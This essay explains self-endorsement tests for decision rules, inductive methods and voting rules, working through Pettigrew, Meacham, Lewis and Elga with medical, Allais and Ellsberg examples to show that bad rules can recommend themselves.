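# Bad rules that recommend themselves, and what self-endorsement can prove

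## How a rule can be asked to judge itself

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when one does not know what each option will bring. Much of it concerns decision rules. A decision rule is a function that takes a choice situation, together with the chooser's credences (degrees of belief, expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1) and utilities (numbers for how much the chooser values each outcome), and returns the options it permits. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have proposed many such rules, which give different answers even for simple choices. Picking a decision rule is itself a choice, so one way to compare rules is to apply each one to that choice and check whether it permits its own use. A rule is self-recommending if it does and self-undermining if it does not.

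Inductive rules, which are systematic ways of going from observed evidence to predictions or degrees of belief, can be checked in the same way, and so can systems of proof. In all these fields, a rule's approval of itself is called self-endorsement, and each field has some very bad rules that endorse themselves. Why they do, and how much evidence self-endorsement provides, depend on exactly what the check consists of. This is easiest to see with decision rules.

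### Expected utility and a choice of medicine

*On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew 2023) uses a medical example in which a patient has one of two illnesses and the doctor cannot tell which. The patient's current state has utility 3. Medicine 1 almost cures Illness 1 (utility 9) and does nothing for Illness 2 (utility 3). Medicine 2 makes Illness 1 worse (utility 0) and completely cures Illness 2 (utility 10). The patient has credence 0.4 in Illness 1 and 0.6 in Illness 2.

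The expected utility of an option is the sum of its utilities in each possible state of the world, each multiplied by the credence in that state. Medicine 1 has an expected utility of (0.4 × 9) + (0.6 × 3) = 5.4, and Medicine 2 has (0.4 × 0) + (0.6 × 10) = 6. Expected utility theory permits only the options with the highest expected utility, so here it permits only Medicine 2.

Other rules differ. Maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes, permits only Medicine 1, because a worst outcome of 3 is better than one of 0. People can try to settle such disagreements by appealing to intuitions about particular cases or to general principles that sound right, but Pettigrew expects both approaches to end in stalemate because people will disagree about whether the intuition or the principle is more convincing. But a decision rule is a means to the chooser's ends, whatever they are, so it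 seems fair to ask how well it serves them.

The traditional test is to find a series of choices on which a rule does badly. For example, a follower of Maximin might first choose between 1 unit of utility for sure and a gamble that gives 3 units if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it does not. The second choice is between 1 unit for sure and a gamble that gives 3 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. The follower takes the sure unit both times, for a total of 2. Taking both gambles would have given 3 in any weather.

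Pettigrew thinks this proves less than it seems to, since a rule that does badly on one hand-picked series might make up for it elsewhere. *Choosing from a point of view*, a lecture handout (Pettigrew 2025), describes an agent for whom this happens. She follows risk-weighted expected utility theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak developed for people who dislike risk. The rule starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a transformed version of the probability of doing at least that well. This agent is very cautious and cubes the probability. She values a bet that gains 2 or loses 1 at even odds at −1 + 3 × 0.5³, or about −0.63, so she declines it. If she is offered two such bets, one on a tennis player winning and one on the same player losing, she passes up a sure gain of 1 by declining both. But suppose that beforehand she thought it just as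 likely that both bets would be on the player winning. Accepting everything would then bring 1 with probability one half, 4 with probability one quarter and −2 with probability one quarter. Her rule values that at about −0.69, less than the 0 she gets from always declining, so it favours declining even though she may miss a sure gain.

Judging how well a rule performs requires weighing some situations against others. Decision rules are meant to do that weighing. Taking the weights from a rival rule would beg the question, so we have to use the rule being tested.

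### The test, step by step

Before the idea was applied to decisions, Lewis (1971), in *Immodest Inductive Methods*, called an inductive method immodest if, by its own estimates, it is at least as accurate as any rival. He compared a method that fails this condition to an issue of *Consumer Bulletin* that rates its competitor *Consumer Reports* a best buy and itself unacceptable. Nobody who read that issue could completely trust the magazine. Someone who trusts such a method and wants accuracy should act on its estimates and switch to another method, then switch again if the new one has the same defect. Lewis concluded that immodesty is necessary for stable trust.

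In a 1982 passage quoted in Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Brian Skyrms calls a sequence of choices a "world" and observes that the question of which decision rule to use throughout a world "is itself a decision problem". A rule may favour a conflicting rule in some worlds, while in others it "will be self-recommending".

Meacham made this idea precise. Call a pair of credences and utilities a perspective. A rule is self-recommending from a perspective when, given those credences and utilities, the complete plans that describe how a follower of the rule would act are among the plans the rule ranks best. No sensible rule could meet this standard from every perspective, so Meacham considers only agents who believe three things about themselves. First, they expect to update their credences by conditionalization, the standard method, which sets one's new credence in a claim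 equal to one's old credence in it given the evidence. An agent who has seen a coin land heads, and knows she will forget it before the betting opens, doesn't meet this condition, and she would do better with the plan "always bet on heads" than with her usual rule. Second, they expect their utilities to stay fixed, unlike someone who cares about happiness today and foresees caring only about money later. Third, they see almost no chance of deviating from the rule. An alcoholic who likes the atmosphere in a bar ranks "go and don't drink" above "stay at home", but she knows that she would drink if she went. In each of these cases, the rule ranks another plan above its own because of a defect in the agent, not in the rule.

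The fullest version of the test comes from Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*. It has four steps.

1. List the choice situations the agent might face, and give her a credence for each, in addition to her credences about the state of the world.
2. List the picking strategies. A picking strategy is a plan that names one option for every choice situation.
3. Score each strategy by its results. If the agent faces a certain situation in a certain state of the world, the strategy's utility is the utility, in that state, of the option it names for that situation.
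4. The strategies now have the same form as ordinary options: each has a utility in every possible case, and the agent has a credence in every case. Apply the rule to them, and see whether it permits a strategy that follows the rule.

For example, the agent might write instructions for a stockbroker before she knows what the market will offer, or choose a proxy whose habits she knows.

Many rules permit several options in the same situation, so different strategies can follow the same rule. In the lecture, Pettigrew classifies rules by whom an agent who uses them would accept as a proxy. If her rule is strongly self-recommending, she would accept anyone who uses it. If it is weakly self-undermining, she would refuse some of its users, and if it is strongly self-undermining, she would refuse them all.

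The weak kind of failure is easy to produce. Suppose an agent cannot settle on a single credence that it will rain and works with two, 0.4 and 0.6. The rule E-Admissibility permits her any option that is best on at least one of them. If she is offered a choice between £10 for sure and £20 if it stays dry, she may take either, and the same is true if the £20 depends on rain instead. Now suppose the two offers are equally likely, and a proxy choosing for her always takes the £10. Each of the proxy's choices is permitted. But at credence 0.4, a proxy who bets on dry weather and refuses to bet on rain has an expected return of £11, and at credence 0.6 the opposite proxy does. The cautious proxy is not best at either credence, so E-Admissibility forbids that strategy. Pettigrew and colleagues do not count this as self-undermining in the full sense, since the rule still permits other strategies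 that follow it. The agent has to coordinate her choices across two situations, though she will face only one.

### Why expected utility theory passes

Let m(D) be the agent's credence that she will face situation D. Suppose that this is independent of the state of the world, and that her choice of strategy changes neither. Write s(D) for the option that strategy s names in situation D. The expected utility of the whole strategy is then

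EU(s) = the sum, over all situations D, of m(D) × EU(s(D)).

The expected utility of a strategy is the average expected utility of the options it selects, weighted by m(D), the agent's credence that it will face situation D. Let s be a strategy that follows expected utility theory, and s′ any other strategy. In each situation, no available option has higher expected utility than the one s selects, so EU(s(D)) is at least as large as EU(s′(D)). Since m(D) is never negative, multiplying both sides by it and summing over all situations preserves the inequality. EU(s) is therefore at least as large as EU(s′), so expected utility theory permits s. If s′ selects an inferior option in situations to which the agent gives positive credence, EU(s) is strictly larger, and the theory does not permit s′. The only other strategies it permits are those that differ from its own solely in situations the agent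 is certain not to face.

The lecture illustrates the proof with Verity, who has credence 1/3 that a tennis player will win. Someone will offer her a bet that pays £10 if the player wins, at a price she does not yet know. Suppose every price from £0 to £10 is equally likely. Under expected utility theory, she buys the bet below £3.33 and refuses it above that. A proxy with a lower cut-off would refuse bets that Verity expects to profit from, and one with a higher cut-off would buy bets on which she expects to lose.

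Pettigrew and colleagues show that the result still holds if the situation an agent faces carries information about the state of the world, as long as the agent conditionalizes on that information. But they must assume that acts have no bearing on states. Meacham shows that without this assumption, both leading versions of expected utility theory can fail to recommend themselves.

### A failure with numbers

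In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described four lotteries, each with 100 tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| 1B | £0 | £5m | £1m |
| 2A | £1m | £1m | £0 |
| 2B | £0 | £5m | £0 |

Many people prefer 1A to 1B and 2B to 2A. Expected utility theory rules out this pair of preferences, because the A and B lotteries differ only on the first eleven tickets, and in the same way in both pairs. Several rival rules, including Buchak's, exist largely to permit these preferences.

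Pettigrew and colleagues turn the lotteries into a problem about instructions. An agent with the Allais preferences has an 11% chance of being offered a choice between two stocks, and an 89% chance of receiving £1m instead. Safe pays £1m whatever happens. Risky pays £5m, or nothing if a certain company goes bust, which she thinks has probability 1/11. Suppose her rule picks Risky when she faces this choice. She must tell her stockbroker today which stock to buy if the offer comes.

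If she writes "Risky", she gets lottery 1B, with a 1/11 × 11% = 1% chance of nothing, a 10/11 × 11% = 10% chance of £5m and an 89% chance of £1m. If she writes "Safe", she gets lottery 1A, which is £1m for certain. If her rule is structural, meaning that its verdicts depend only on probabilities and utilities and never on what the options are about, it ranks writing "Safe" above writing "Risky", just as it ranks 1A above 1B. She would then want the stockbroker to choose the safe option, even though she would choose the risky one in the stockbroker's place.

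If her rule picks Safe in the direct choice, its instruction can still conflict with that choice. When the 89% outcome is nothing instead of £1m, the two instructions become lotteries 2A and 2B, and she instructs the stockbroker to buy Risky. If she is indifferent between the stocks, adding £1 to each of Risky's payouts makes her choose Risky directly but is too small a change to reverse her preference for 1A.

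Allais's figures are only one way to get this result. Any violation of what economists call Independence produces it. Independence is the principle that someone who prefers one option to another should also prefer a given chance of the first to the same chance of the second, when the alternative outcome is the same in both. A given chance of getting an option has the same probabilities and payoffs as the same chance of facing a choice in which one takes that option, so a structural rule treats the two alike.

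### Must a correct rule recommend itself?

The main argument that a correct rule cannot be self-undermining is a reductio. A self-undermining rule forbids choosing in accordance with it. If such a rule were correct, the options it forbids would be exactly the ones that are irrational to choose, so choosing in accordance with the correct rule would be irrational. Pettigrew and colleagues take that to be absurd and conclude that no such rule is correct.

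The argument depends entirely on the claim of absurdity. It might well be irrational to use a correct rule that takes a week of calculation or that one is bound to misapply. The test excludes both cases by assuming that using the rule takes no time or effort and always succeeds, and the rule still forbids its own use.

A second argument concerns which verdict the agent with the stockbroker should act on at the moment of choice. Her rule now picks Risky, but an hour earlier the same rule would have had her commit herself to Safe. People sometimes have good reason to bind themselves in advance. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew the Sirens would change what he wanted, and others might bind themselves because a predictor rewards those who have done so. Neither reason applies in the stock case, where the agent's values stay the same and her commitment has no effect on what she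 will be offered. Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a related principle, that any plan it is rational to choose should also be rational to carry out, and notes that some forms of causal decision theory (the version of expected utility theory that assesses acts by their effects) violate it. So not every decision theorist already accepts that plans and acts must agree.

Defenders of risk-sensitive rules have several replies. They could say that the rule was only ever meant for ordinary choices, not for choices between strategies. This looks weak, because their rules depend only on the structure of a choice, and for every choice between strategies there is an ordinary choice with the same probabilities and payoffs. The stockbroker's instructions, for example, are the Allais lotteries. To treat the two kinds of choice differently, the rule would have to depend on what the options are about, and its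 defenders would have to explain why it should.

A more interesting reply gives up conditionalization. The conflict arises because the agent's credence that the company will go bust stays at 1/11 when she learns that the offer has come. If the news made her more pessimistic about the company, she could pick Safe on the spot and agree with her own instructions. The critic can't simply insist on conditionalization, since several standard arguments for it assume that rational agents maximize expected utility. Pettigrew and colleagues concede that this is a way out but call it "a significant bullet to bite". The reply may be even harder to accept than that phrase suggests, because the offer carries no information about the company and yet has to change her opinion of its prospects. Her opinion also has to change when the alternative was £1m but not when the alternative was nothing.

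The last reply is that the example is rigged. Nobody has exactly an 11% chance of facing exactly this choice, and an agent with other expectations might find that her rule recommends itself. An agent who is certain which choice she will face always finds this. Pettigrew and colleagues answer first by analogy with Dutch book arguments, which show that someone whose credences violate the probability axioms will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. On a common reading, the existence of such a set reveals an inconsistency, whether or not any bookmaker ever offers it. Pettigrew has argued elsewhere that the existence of such bets is not enough to show that someone is irrational, so it is unsurprising that he and his colleagues look for a stronger answer.

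The results for Buchak's rule come from a set of calculations, not a general theorem. The agent knows that she will choose between two options whose results depend on which of two states obtains, but she does not know what the payoffs will be. The calculations covered credences from 0.1 to 0.9 in the first state, raised probabilities to various powers from 0.5 to 2 to represent different attitudes to risk, and used payoffs drawn from 25 bounded distributions, including the uniform one. In every case the rule ranked some other strategy above its own, and at least one such strategy followed the same rule with a different attitude to risk.

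Verity's bet shows that a risk-sensitive rule can reject itself without much rigging of the agent's expectations. If she follows Buchak's rule and squares her probabilities, with the same credence of 1/3 and the same even spread of prices, she buys at any known price below about £1.11. But if she applies the rule to strategies before she knows the price, buying below £1.11 is worth roughly −£0.07 to her, and sending a proxy who never buys is worth 0. She would therefore rather send someone who refuses bets that she would take. An even spread of prices is about the least contrived uncertainty she could have, so the charge of rigging fails here. It is still a reason for caution about how far the result extends, because a risk-sensitive rule can approve of itself when the agent has the right expectations.

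### What passing leaves open

Pettigrew and colleagues say at the outset that the test can only shorten the list of candidates, and that a rule that passes may still be inadequate. Maximin is one such rule. It scores a strategy by its worst result across all situations and states. In the situation where Maximin itself does worst, it has already chosen the option with the best worst case, so every other strategy has a worst case at least as bad there, and none scores higher. Pettigrew (2022) gives this proof in *Self-recommending decision theories* but also lists Maximin's faults. The rule prefers £1 for sure to a gamble with a 99% chance of £10 trillion and a 1% chance of 99p. In the rain example, it also settled for 2 units when 3 were certain.

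Lewis had drawn the same conclusion about inductive methods, that immodesty is necessary but not sufficient. He cites a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal-gazing was reliable, and saw the answer "Yes". He also tried to get more out of the test by applying it to a family of methods from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap that differ in how cautiously they generalize. He calculated that exactly one of them passes on any given evidence. When the evidence is a single object of a certain kind, the method that passes is absurd, because it requires complete certainty that any other given object is of that kind too. A critic replied a year later that Lewis had set up the equations wrongly, and that with the error corrected all the admissible methods in the family pass, in which case the test can't choose between them.

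Consistency, self-endorsement and correctness are therefore different properties. A rule is consistent, in the sense used here, if its verdicts on single choices never conflict with its verdicts on strategies. Whether a rule endorses itself depends on what the agent expects. The rule of the agent with the Allais preferences endorses itself when she is certain to face the stock choice, but not when the chance is 11%. A rule is correct if the options it permits are the ones it is rational to choose. The reductio, if sound, shows that a correct rule endorses itself, at least where acts do not influence states, but it does not show that a rule that endorses itself is correct. Pettigrew and colleagues give the example of a rule that permits every option, which is consistent and endorses itself under any expectations but is not correct.

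## Rules that permit everything, score all rules alike or seek the worst

The rule that permits every option passes the test because it forbids nothing. But it also permits the strategies of every rival, so it gives an agent no guidance in choosing among rules.

One way of scoring rules even puts the rule that permits everything at the top. If a rule permits several options, it doesn't determine which one the agent will take, so giving the rule a single score requires some assumption about that. Pettigrew and colleagues consider crediting each rule with the best result among the options it permits. No rule can then beat the one that permits everything, because it always permits the best available option. They answer that this way of scoring needs a justification, since it's unclear why an agent should expect to do that well by using the rule. For example, an agent using the rule that permits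 everything might take the worst option.

### Lenient rules that fail anyway

In his 2023 draft, Pettigrew says of a lenient rule that "if it doesn't rule much out, it won't rule itself out". But he found an exception among rules for agents with imprecise credences. Suppose the patient in the medical example can say only that her credence in Illness 1 is between 0.3 and 0.5. Medicine 1 then has an expected utility between 4.8 and 6, and Medicine 2 between 5 and 7. A rule called Global Dominance forbids an option only if its highest expected utility is below the lowest expected utility of some alternative. The two ranges overlap, so the rule permits both medicines.

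Pettigrew applied this rule to an agent who will choose between two options whose payoffs depend on which of two states holds. Each of the four payoffs is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Global Dominance forbids its own use if her credence in one state ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, for example, or from 0.25 or less to 1.

The extreme case, a credence range from 0 to 1, can be worked out by hand. Global Dominance then forbids an option only if its better payoff is lower than the other option's worse payoff. With four random payoffs, this happens in a third of choices, and the remaining option has an average payoff of 0.7. In the other two-thirds, the rule permits both options, and an agent who picks without regard to the payoffs averages 0.5. Her overall average is about 0.567. If she had instead given each state a credence of 0.5, the midpoint of her range, and maximized expected utility,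 she would have averaged about 0.617. The two states are interchangeable, so these averages are the same at every credence in her range. The highest expected utility of using Global Dominance is therefore below the lowest expected utility of the alternative, so Global Dominance forbids its own use when that alternative is available.

The rule fails because averaging narrows the ranges of expected utility. In a single choice, the two options' ranges across her credences are usually wide enough to overlap. When expected utility is averaged over all the choices she might face, each strategy's range shrinks, here to a single number. So a rule that seldom forbids an option can forbid a great many strategies.

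The failure also depends on her picking arbitrarily. If she settled every open choice by maximizing expected utility at credence 0.5, she would still be following Global Dominance, because the rule never forbids an option that is best at some credence in her range. By the same reasoning, it would permit her strategy. Pettigrew's companion post, *Self-recommending decision theories for imprecise probabilities* (2022), assumes random picking. Under that assumption, all six rules it examines rank expected utility theory at credence 0.35 above themselves for an agent with three options and a credence between 0.3 and 0.4.

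Two of the six rules are E-Admissibility and Maximality. E-Admissibility permits any option that is best on at least one of the agent's credences. Maximality is more lenient and forbids an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected utility at every credence in the range. In one of the 2023 calculations, with three options and credences ranging from 0.3 to 0.6, Maximality ranks E-Admissibility above itself.

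In their 2025 article, Pettigrew and colleagues reach a milder verdict, because they judge each strategy separately and don't tie a rule to one way of picking. They use a version of a problem that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion, and someone draws one ball. The agent is equally likely to face a choice between bets 1E and 1F or a choice between bets 2E and 2F.

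| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1E | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| 1F | £1 | £11 | £1 |
| 2E | £11 | £1 | £11 |
| 2F | £0 | £10 | £10 |

Many people pick 1E and 2F, whose odds they know. Γ-Maximin, a rule that ranks options by their lowest expected utility, also recommends these options. But the strategy of picking 1E and 2F is worth £5 on average whatever the colour of the ball, while picking 1F and 2E is worth £6. Γ-Maximin therefore forbids the only strategy that follows it in both choices.

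E-Admissibility permits both bets in each choice, so all four strategies follow it. When applied to whole strategies, it forbids only the popular one, 1E and 2F. 1E maximizes expected utility only if the credence in black is at most 7/30, and 2F only if it is at least 13/30, so no single credence supports both. Maximality also forbids that strategy when the two choices are equally likely, but it forbids none of the four if the chance of the choice between 1E and 1F is only 0.1.

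In general, E-Admissibility permits a strategy if a single credence in the agent's range would justify all of its picks. If she treats the choice she will face as independent of the state of the world, it permits only these strategies and any that differ from them only in choices she is certain not to face. The same holds for Maximality if she also has precise credences about which choice she will face, spread widely enough that exact ties have zero probability. If she tosses a coin between the permitted options, usually no single credence will justify all her picks. Defenders can accept this and say that she should coordinate her picks. Pettigrew and colleagues wonder how much that position differs from the view that she should have one precise credence and that her evidence leaves her some freedom about which.

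### When every rule gets the same score

Maximin is much stricter than these rules, but the reason it passes does little to recommend it. Suppose again that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent thinks any choice might come up. She might then face a choice in which every option pays 0 in the same state. No rule can get her more than 0 there, so all rules tie with a worst case of 0. Maximin therefore permits its own use, but it also permits using Maximax, which ranks options by their best outcomes, or a rule that always picks the option with the worst worst case.

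Maximax also ties all rules, this time at 1, because every rule might face a choice in which all the options yield 1 in the same state. Leonard Hurwicz, who studied choice without probabilities at the Cowles Commission in Chicago, proposed a compromise that ranks options by a weighted average of their best and worst outcomes. This also ties all rules, whatever the weight. With a weight of 0.3 on the best outcome, for example, every rule scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

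The ties arise because the agent's expectations are broad. If she expects only the two bets on rain from the previous section, always taking the sure unit has a worst case of 1, and every other strategy has a worst case of 0. Maximin then permits only its own strategy. Broad expectations normally make the test harder to pass, since a rule has to do well in more cases, but they make it trivial for Maximin.

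Pettigrew points out that Maximin also permits weakly dominated options, where some alternative is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. For example, if one option yields 0 in the first state and ½ in the second, and another yields 0 in the first and 1 in the second, Maximin permits both. He repairs this with Maximin+, which forbids an option if an alternative has a better worst case or weakly dominates it.

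Maximin+ passes too. All rules still have a worst case of 0, so Maximin+ could forbid its own use only if another rule weakly dominated it. That rule would have to do better than Maximin+ in at least one state of some choice, and at least as well in the other state. The other rule's pick in that choice would then weakly dominate Maximin+'s pick, which is impossible because Maximin+ never picks a weakly dominated option.

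By the same argument, Maximin+ permits every strategy that never picks a weakly dominated option, so the repair rules out very little. The permitted strategies include one that follows a version of Maximax with the same repair, so Maximin+ can't rank the most cautious approach above the most reckless. It also still ranks the sure £1 above the almost certain fortune in *Self-recommending decision theories*, because neither option dominates the other.

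### Certainty about the choice ahead

An agent who knows exactly which choice she will face doesn't need to average over possible choices. In every state, each strategy is worth the same as the option it picks, so choosing among strategies amounts to making the original choice. As Pettigrew and colleagues note, a rule that gives a definite verdict on that choice therefore permits its own use and forbids the use of any rule that disagrees. If the patient is certain to face the choice between the two medicines, Maximin and expected utility theory each forbid her to use the other.

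A rule that permits more than one option can have problems even here. Suppose the patient works with just two credences in Illness 1, 0.3 and 0.5. E-Admissibility permits either medicine but forbids tossing a coin between them, because at each credence one of the medicines is worth more than the toss. At 0.3 the toss is worth 5.9 and Medicine 2 is worth 7, while at 0.5 the toss is worth 5.5 and Medicine 1 is worth 6.

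Even a very bad rule recommends itself if it is definite and the agent is certain which options she will have. One example is a rule that permits only the option with the second-highest expected utility. A patient with credence 0.4 in Illness 1 can choose Medicine 2 (expected utility 6), Medicine 1 (5.4) or no treatment (3). The rule picks Medicine 1, and if she is certain to have these three options, it also picks the strategy of taking Medicine 1. But if there is an even chance that the pharmacy has only Medicine 2, she has six strategies.

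| Both medicines in stock | Only Medicine 2 in stock | Expected utility of the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine 2 | Medicine 2 | 6 |
| Medicine 1 | Medicine 2 | 5.7 |
| Medicine 2 | No treatment | 4.5 |
| No treatment | Medicine 2 | 4.5 |
| Medicine 1 | No treatment | 4.2 |
| No treatment | No treatment | 3 |

The second-best rule picks Medicine 1 if both medicines are in stock and no treatment otherwise. That strategy is worth 4.2, but the second-best strategy is worth 5.7, so the rule forbids the strategy it produces. The rule therefore fails the test once the patient is uncertain.

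### Minimizing expected utility

It does not expose the rule behind the bottom row. That rule permits only the options with the lowest expected utility. Given just the two medicines, it permits only Medicine 1, which has an expected utility of 5.4 while the other has 6. If the patient can also go without treatment, it permits only that. Following the rule therefore means refusing treatment whatever is in stock. This strategy has the lowest expected utility of the six in the table, so it is the only one the rule permits.

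Minimizing expected utility permits its own strategies whatever the agent's credences about the choices she will face, not just when the odds are even. Negating every utility gives Medicine 1 utilities of −9 and −3, with an expected utility of −5.4, and Medicine 2 utilities of 0 and −10, with an expected utility of −6. Expected utility theory, applied to these numbers, picks Medicine 1, just as minimizing did with the original ones. The proof that expected utility theory permits its own strategies works for any utilities that are bounded above and below, and the negatives of bounded utilities are also bounded, so the proof covers minimizing too. Minimizing also forbids all other strategies, except those that differ only in choices she is certain not to face. These results follow from the theorem that Pettigrew and colleagues prove, and are not separate findings of theirs.

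Minimizing expected utility thus passes more convincingly than Maximin, because it recommends only its own strategies and does so under any expectations. It also passes where Buchak's far more sensible rule fails. It recommends its own strategy because that strategy serves the patient's ends worse than any other.

Utilities here measure how much an agent values each outcome, so a patient who longs to recover but refuses every treatment is choosing badly. Some decision theorists instead define an agent's utilities as whatever numbers make her choices maximize expected utility. They might object that no rule can seek the lowest expected utility, because a patient who seemed to follow one would just want to be ill, and would be maximizing after all. The calculation is the same under both descriptions, so the test can't distinguish a sensible agent with strange wishes from an agent with ordinary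 wishes and a disastrous rule.

The same proof works not only when the sign is reversed but for any rule that maximizes the expected value of a bounded function of utility, because a strategy's score is still the average score of its picks. If the function is constant, all options tie and the result is the rule that permits everything. If the function measures how close a utility is to 3, the patient's current level, the rule keeps her exactly as ill as she is now.

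The square-root rule is cautious because it counts gains for less when the patient is already well off. It scores Medicine 1 at about 2.24 and Medicine 2 at about 1.90, so it picks Medicine 1. It also passes the test, so caution alone can't explain why Buchak's rule fails. Her rule weights each outcome by how it ranks among the other possible outcomes, and mixing several choices into one strategy changes those rankings. The test checks whether a rule weighs strategies in a way that fits how it weighs single options. It doesn't restrict what an agent following the rule pursues, or require the agent's credences to be sensible.

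### The same problem in voting

Voting theorists have studied a similar test, in which a group uses a voting rule to choose its voting rule. In *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, Koray and Slinko assume that voters rank the available rules by the outcomes they would produce on the question at hand. A rule passes if it can choose itself over any finite set of rivals, whatever the voters' preferences.

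Familiar voting rules can fail to choose themselves. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) gives an example with five voters and four options. Three voters put x first and y second, and the other two put y first and x last. Plurality voting, which counts only first places, picks x. The Borda count, which gives points for every place in the ranking, picks y. The three voters who prefer x to y therefore prefer plurality to Borda, so if the group uses the Borda count to choose between the two rules, plurality wins.

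A dictatorship, which always picks one particular voter's favourite, passes the test, and so does an anti-dictatorship, which always picks that voter's least favourite. The voter ranks the anti-dictatorship last because of its outcome, so it picks itself. If another rule would give the same outcome, the definition lets the voter rank the two in either order. According to *Selection closedness and scoring correspondences* (2024), no other kind of rule passes. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* proves that this remains true when the test is made easier by allowing only one rival at a time.

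Ruling out the anti-dictatorship requires a condition on which outcomes are good. In 2000, Semih Koray added unanimity, which requires an option to win if every voter puts it first. If there are at least three options, only dictatorships then remain among the rules that ignore the options' labels. Koray and Slinko used a less effective restriction, comparing rules only with rivals that never pick an option if another would be better for everyone. In their main example, a milder anti-dictatorship survives, which picks the chosen voter's least favourite among the options for which no alternative is better for everyone.

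For decision rules, the natural counterpart of unanimity is a ban on options that do worse in every state than some alternative. The ban excludes minimizing expected utility, which would take a sure 1 over a sure 2, and it excludes aiming for 3. But it does not exclude the square-root rule, or any other rule that maximizes the expected value of something that rises with utility. The patient who hoped the test would choose her medicine still has two rules that pass the test and satisfy the ban, and they pick different medicines, Medicine 1 and Medicine 2.

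## Rules that exempt themselves from criticism

Any decision rule can pass the test, even one that chooses medicines by the colour of the box. It only needs an extra clause saying that, when choosing among rules or strategies, one should choose this rule or a strategy that follows it. The second-best rule failed when the patient was unsure what the pharmacy would have in stock. With the clause added, it picks its own strategy and so recommends itself, but its choices at the pharmacy are as bad as before.

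Decision theorists can block the clause by requiring rules to be structural, meaning that they take account only of probabilities and utilities. Suppose six ordinary gambles have the same chances and payoffs as the patient's six strategies. The amended rule picks the second-best gamble, worth 5.7, but among the strategies it picks its own, worth only 4.2. The two choices differ only in what the options are about, so a structural rule would have to choose the same way in both.

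This requirement does not solve the problem. Minimizing expected utility is structural and passes without any self-exempting clause. The requirement also has no obvious counterpart for inductive rules, which must take subject matter into account. For example, a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature but not about who will win an election. Inductive rules also cover the question of which inductive rule to use. Someone could therefore always believe that her own method is best on that question and believe the daily horoscope on every other subject, and no experience could lead her method to recommend another.

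### Elga's argument

Elga (2010) argues in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* that respectable methods need the same kind of exception as the horoscope reader's, even though that exception looks like cheating. Suppose two friends who respect each other's judgment separately assess a factual claim on the same evidence. One becomes confident that it is true and the other that it is false. On a conciliatory view of disagreement, each should move at least a little towards the other's opinion, whatever the claim is about. Elga's argument against such views has four premises.

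1. A conciliatory view requires its holders to lose confidence in a claim when they learn that a respected adviser rejects it.
2. Respected advisers disagree about how to respond to disagreement. So a conciliatory view sometimes requires its holders to lose confidence in that very view.
3. A person's view on disagreement is part of her inductive method, by which Elga means her fundamental way of taking evidence into account. If the view calls for its own rejection, so does the method.
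4. A method that recommends a competing method over itself gives incoherent advice.

Elga concludes that conciliatory views are incoherent.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about incoherent advice, and Elga adapts his defence of that premise from the philosopher Hartry Field. Two methods compete if they give contrary recommendations for some possible future experience. Suppose that, for someone who sees lightning and then a rainbow, method M recommends belief state X and method N recommends belief state Y, and nobody can be in both states. Suppose M also recommends switching to N after seeing lightning. Someone who sees lightning and then a rainbow can't follow all of M's advice, because M recommends X and also recommends following N, which recommends Y. Adapting a comparison from Lewis, Elga likens M to a magazine that recommends buying only toaster X and also recommends following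 a rival magazine that recommends buying only toaster Y.

Elga argues that someone who becomes less sure of a view about disagreement should also handle her later disagreements differently, which is already a change of method. With some rival views, it will be a change to a competing method. This is his reply to the objection that conciliatory views ask people only to become less sure, not to convert to a rival. His chapter's section on replies to the whole argument reads in full: "There is no good reply. Conciliatory views stand refuted."

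Two other views avoid the problem by giving disagreement no weight. On the stubborn view, disagreement is never a reason to change one's mind. On the right-reasons view, people should believe whatever their original evidence in fact supports, so when two people disagree, the one who read the evidence correctly should keep their belief and the other should switch. Elga thinks neither view is needed and favours a partly conciliatory one, which requires people to move towards the other person's opinion when they disagree about the weather or politics, but not when they disagree about how to respond to disagreement.

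### Twenty-eight years in first place

This restriction seems ad hoc. If other people's opinions matter on so many subjects, it's hard to see why they shouldn't matter on this one, which is difficult and controversial. Elga replies with another story about magazines, in which *Consumer Reports* has ranked itself the best consumer magazine for twenty-eight years in a row. A picky reader complains that the editors are rigorous about toasters and cars but make an exception for magazines, always ranking their own first.

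Elga thinks the editors have a good answer. When they recommend a toaster, they present their recommendation as a good one, so they can't consistently rank contrary recommendations above it. To be consistent, they have to put themselves first. He argues that the same holds for any fundamental method, by which he means one whose use no other method governs or evaluates. Such a method "must be dogmatic with respect to its own correctness". The restriction on conciliatory views is therefore not arbitrary, because it is one case of a requirement on all fundamental methods.

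If the premises are right, this answers the reader's complaint. But the editors of the rival magazine could give the same answer, and so could the horoscope reader. If every fundamental method has to rank itself first to be coherent, then good and bad methods alike will do so, and a subscriber who wants a reliable magazine can't choose one by looking at how each ranks itself. Elga doesn't suggest otherwise. He is defending the editors against a charge of inconsistency, and consistent editors can still rate toasters badly.

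### Can a good method doubt itself?

Elga's critics deny that good methods have to be dogmatic about themselves. Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, points out that conciliatory views don't produce the conflict on their own. Suppose a philosopher's own assessment of the arguments for a theory would give her a credence of 0.9 in it. Her colleagues disagree, so she follows her conciliatory view and lowers her credence to 0.52. She then learns that many of them also reject the conciliatory view, and she becomes less confident in it. According to Elga's argument, she must now raise her credence in the theory above 0.52, which would violate the view. But she could instead stay at 0.52 while doubting the conciliatory view.

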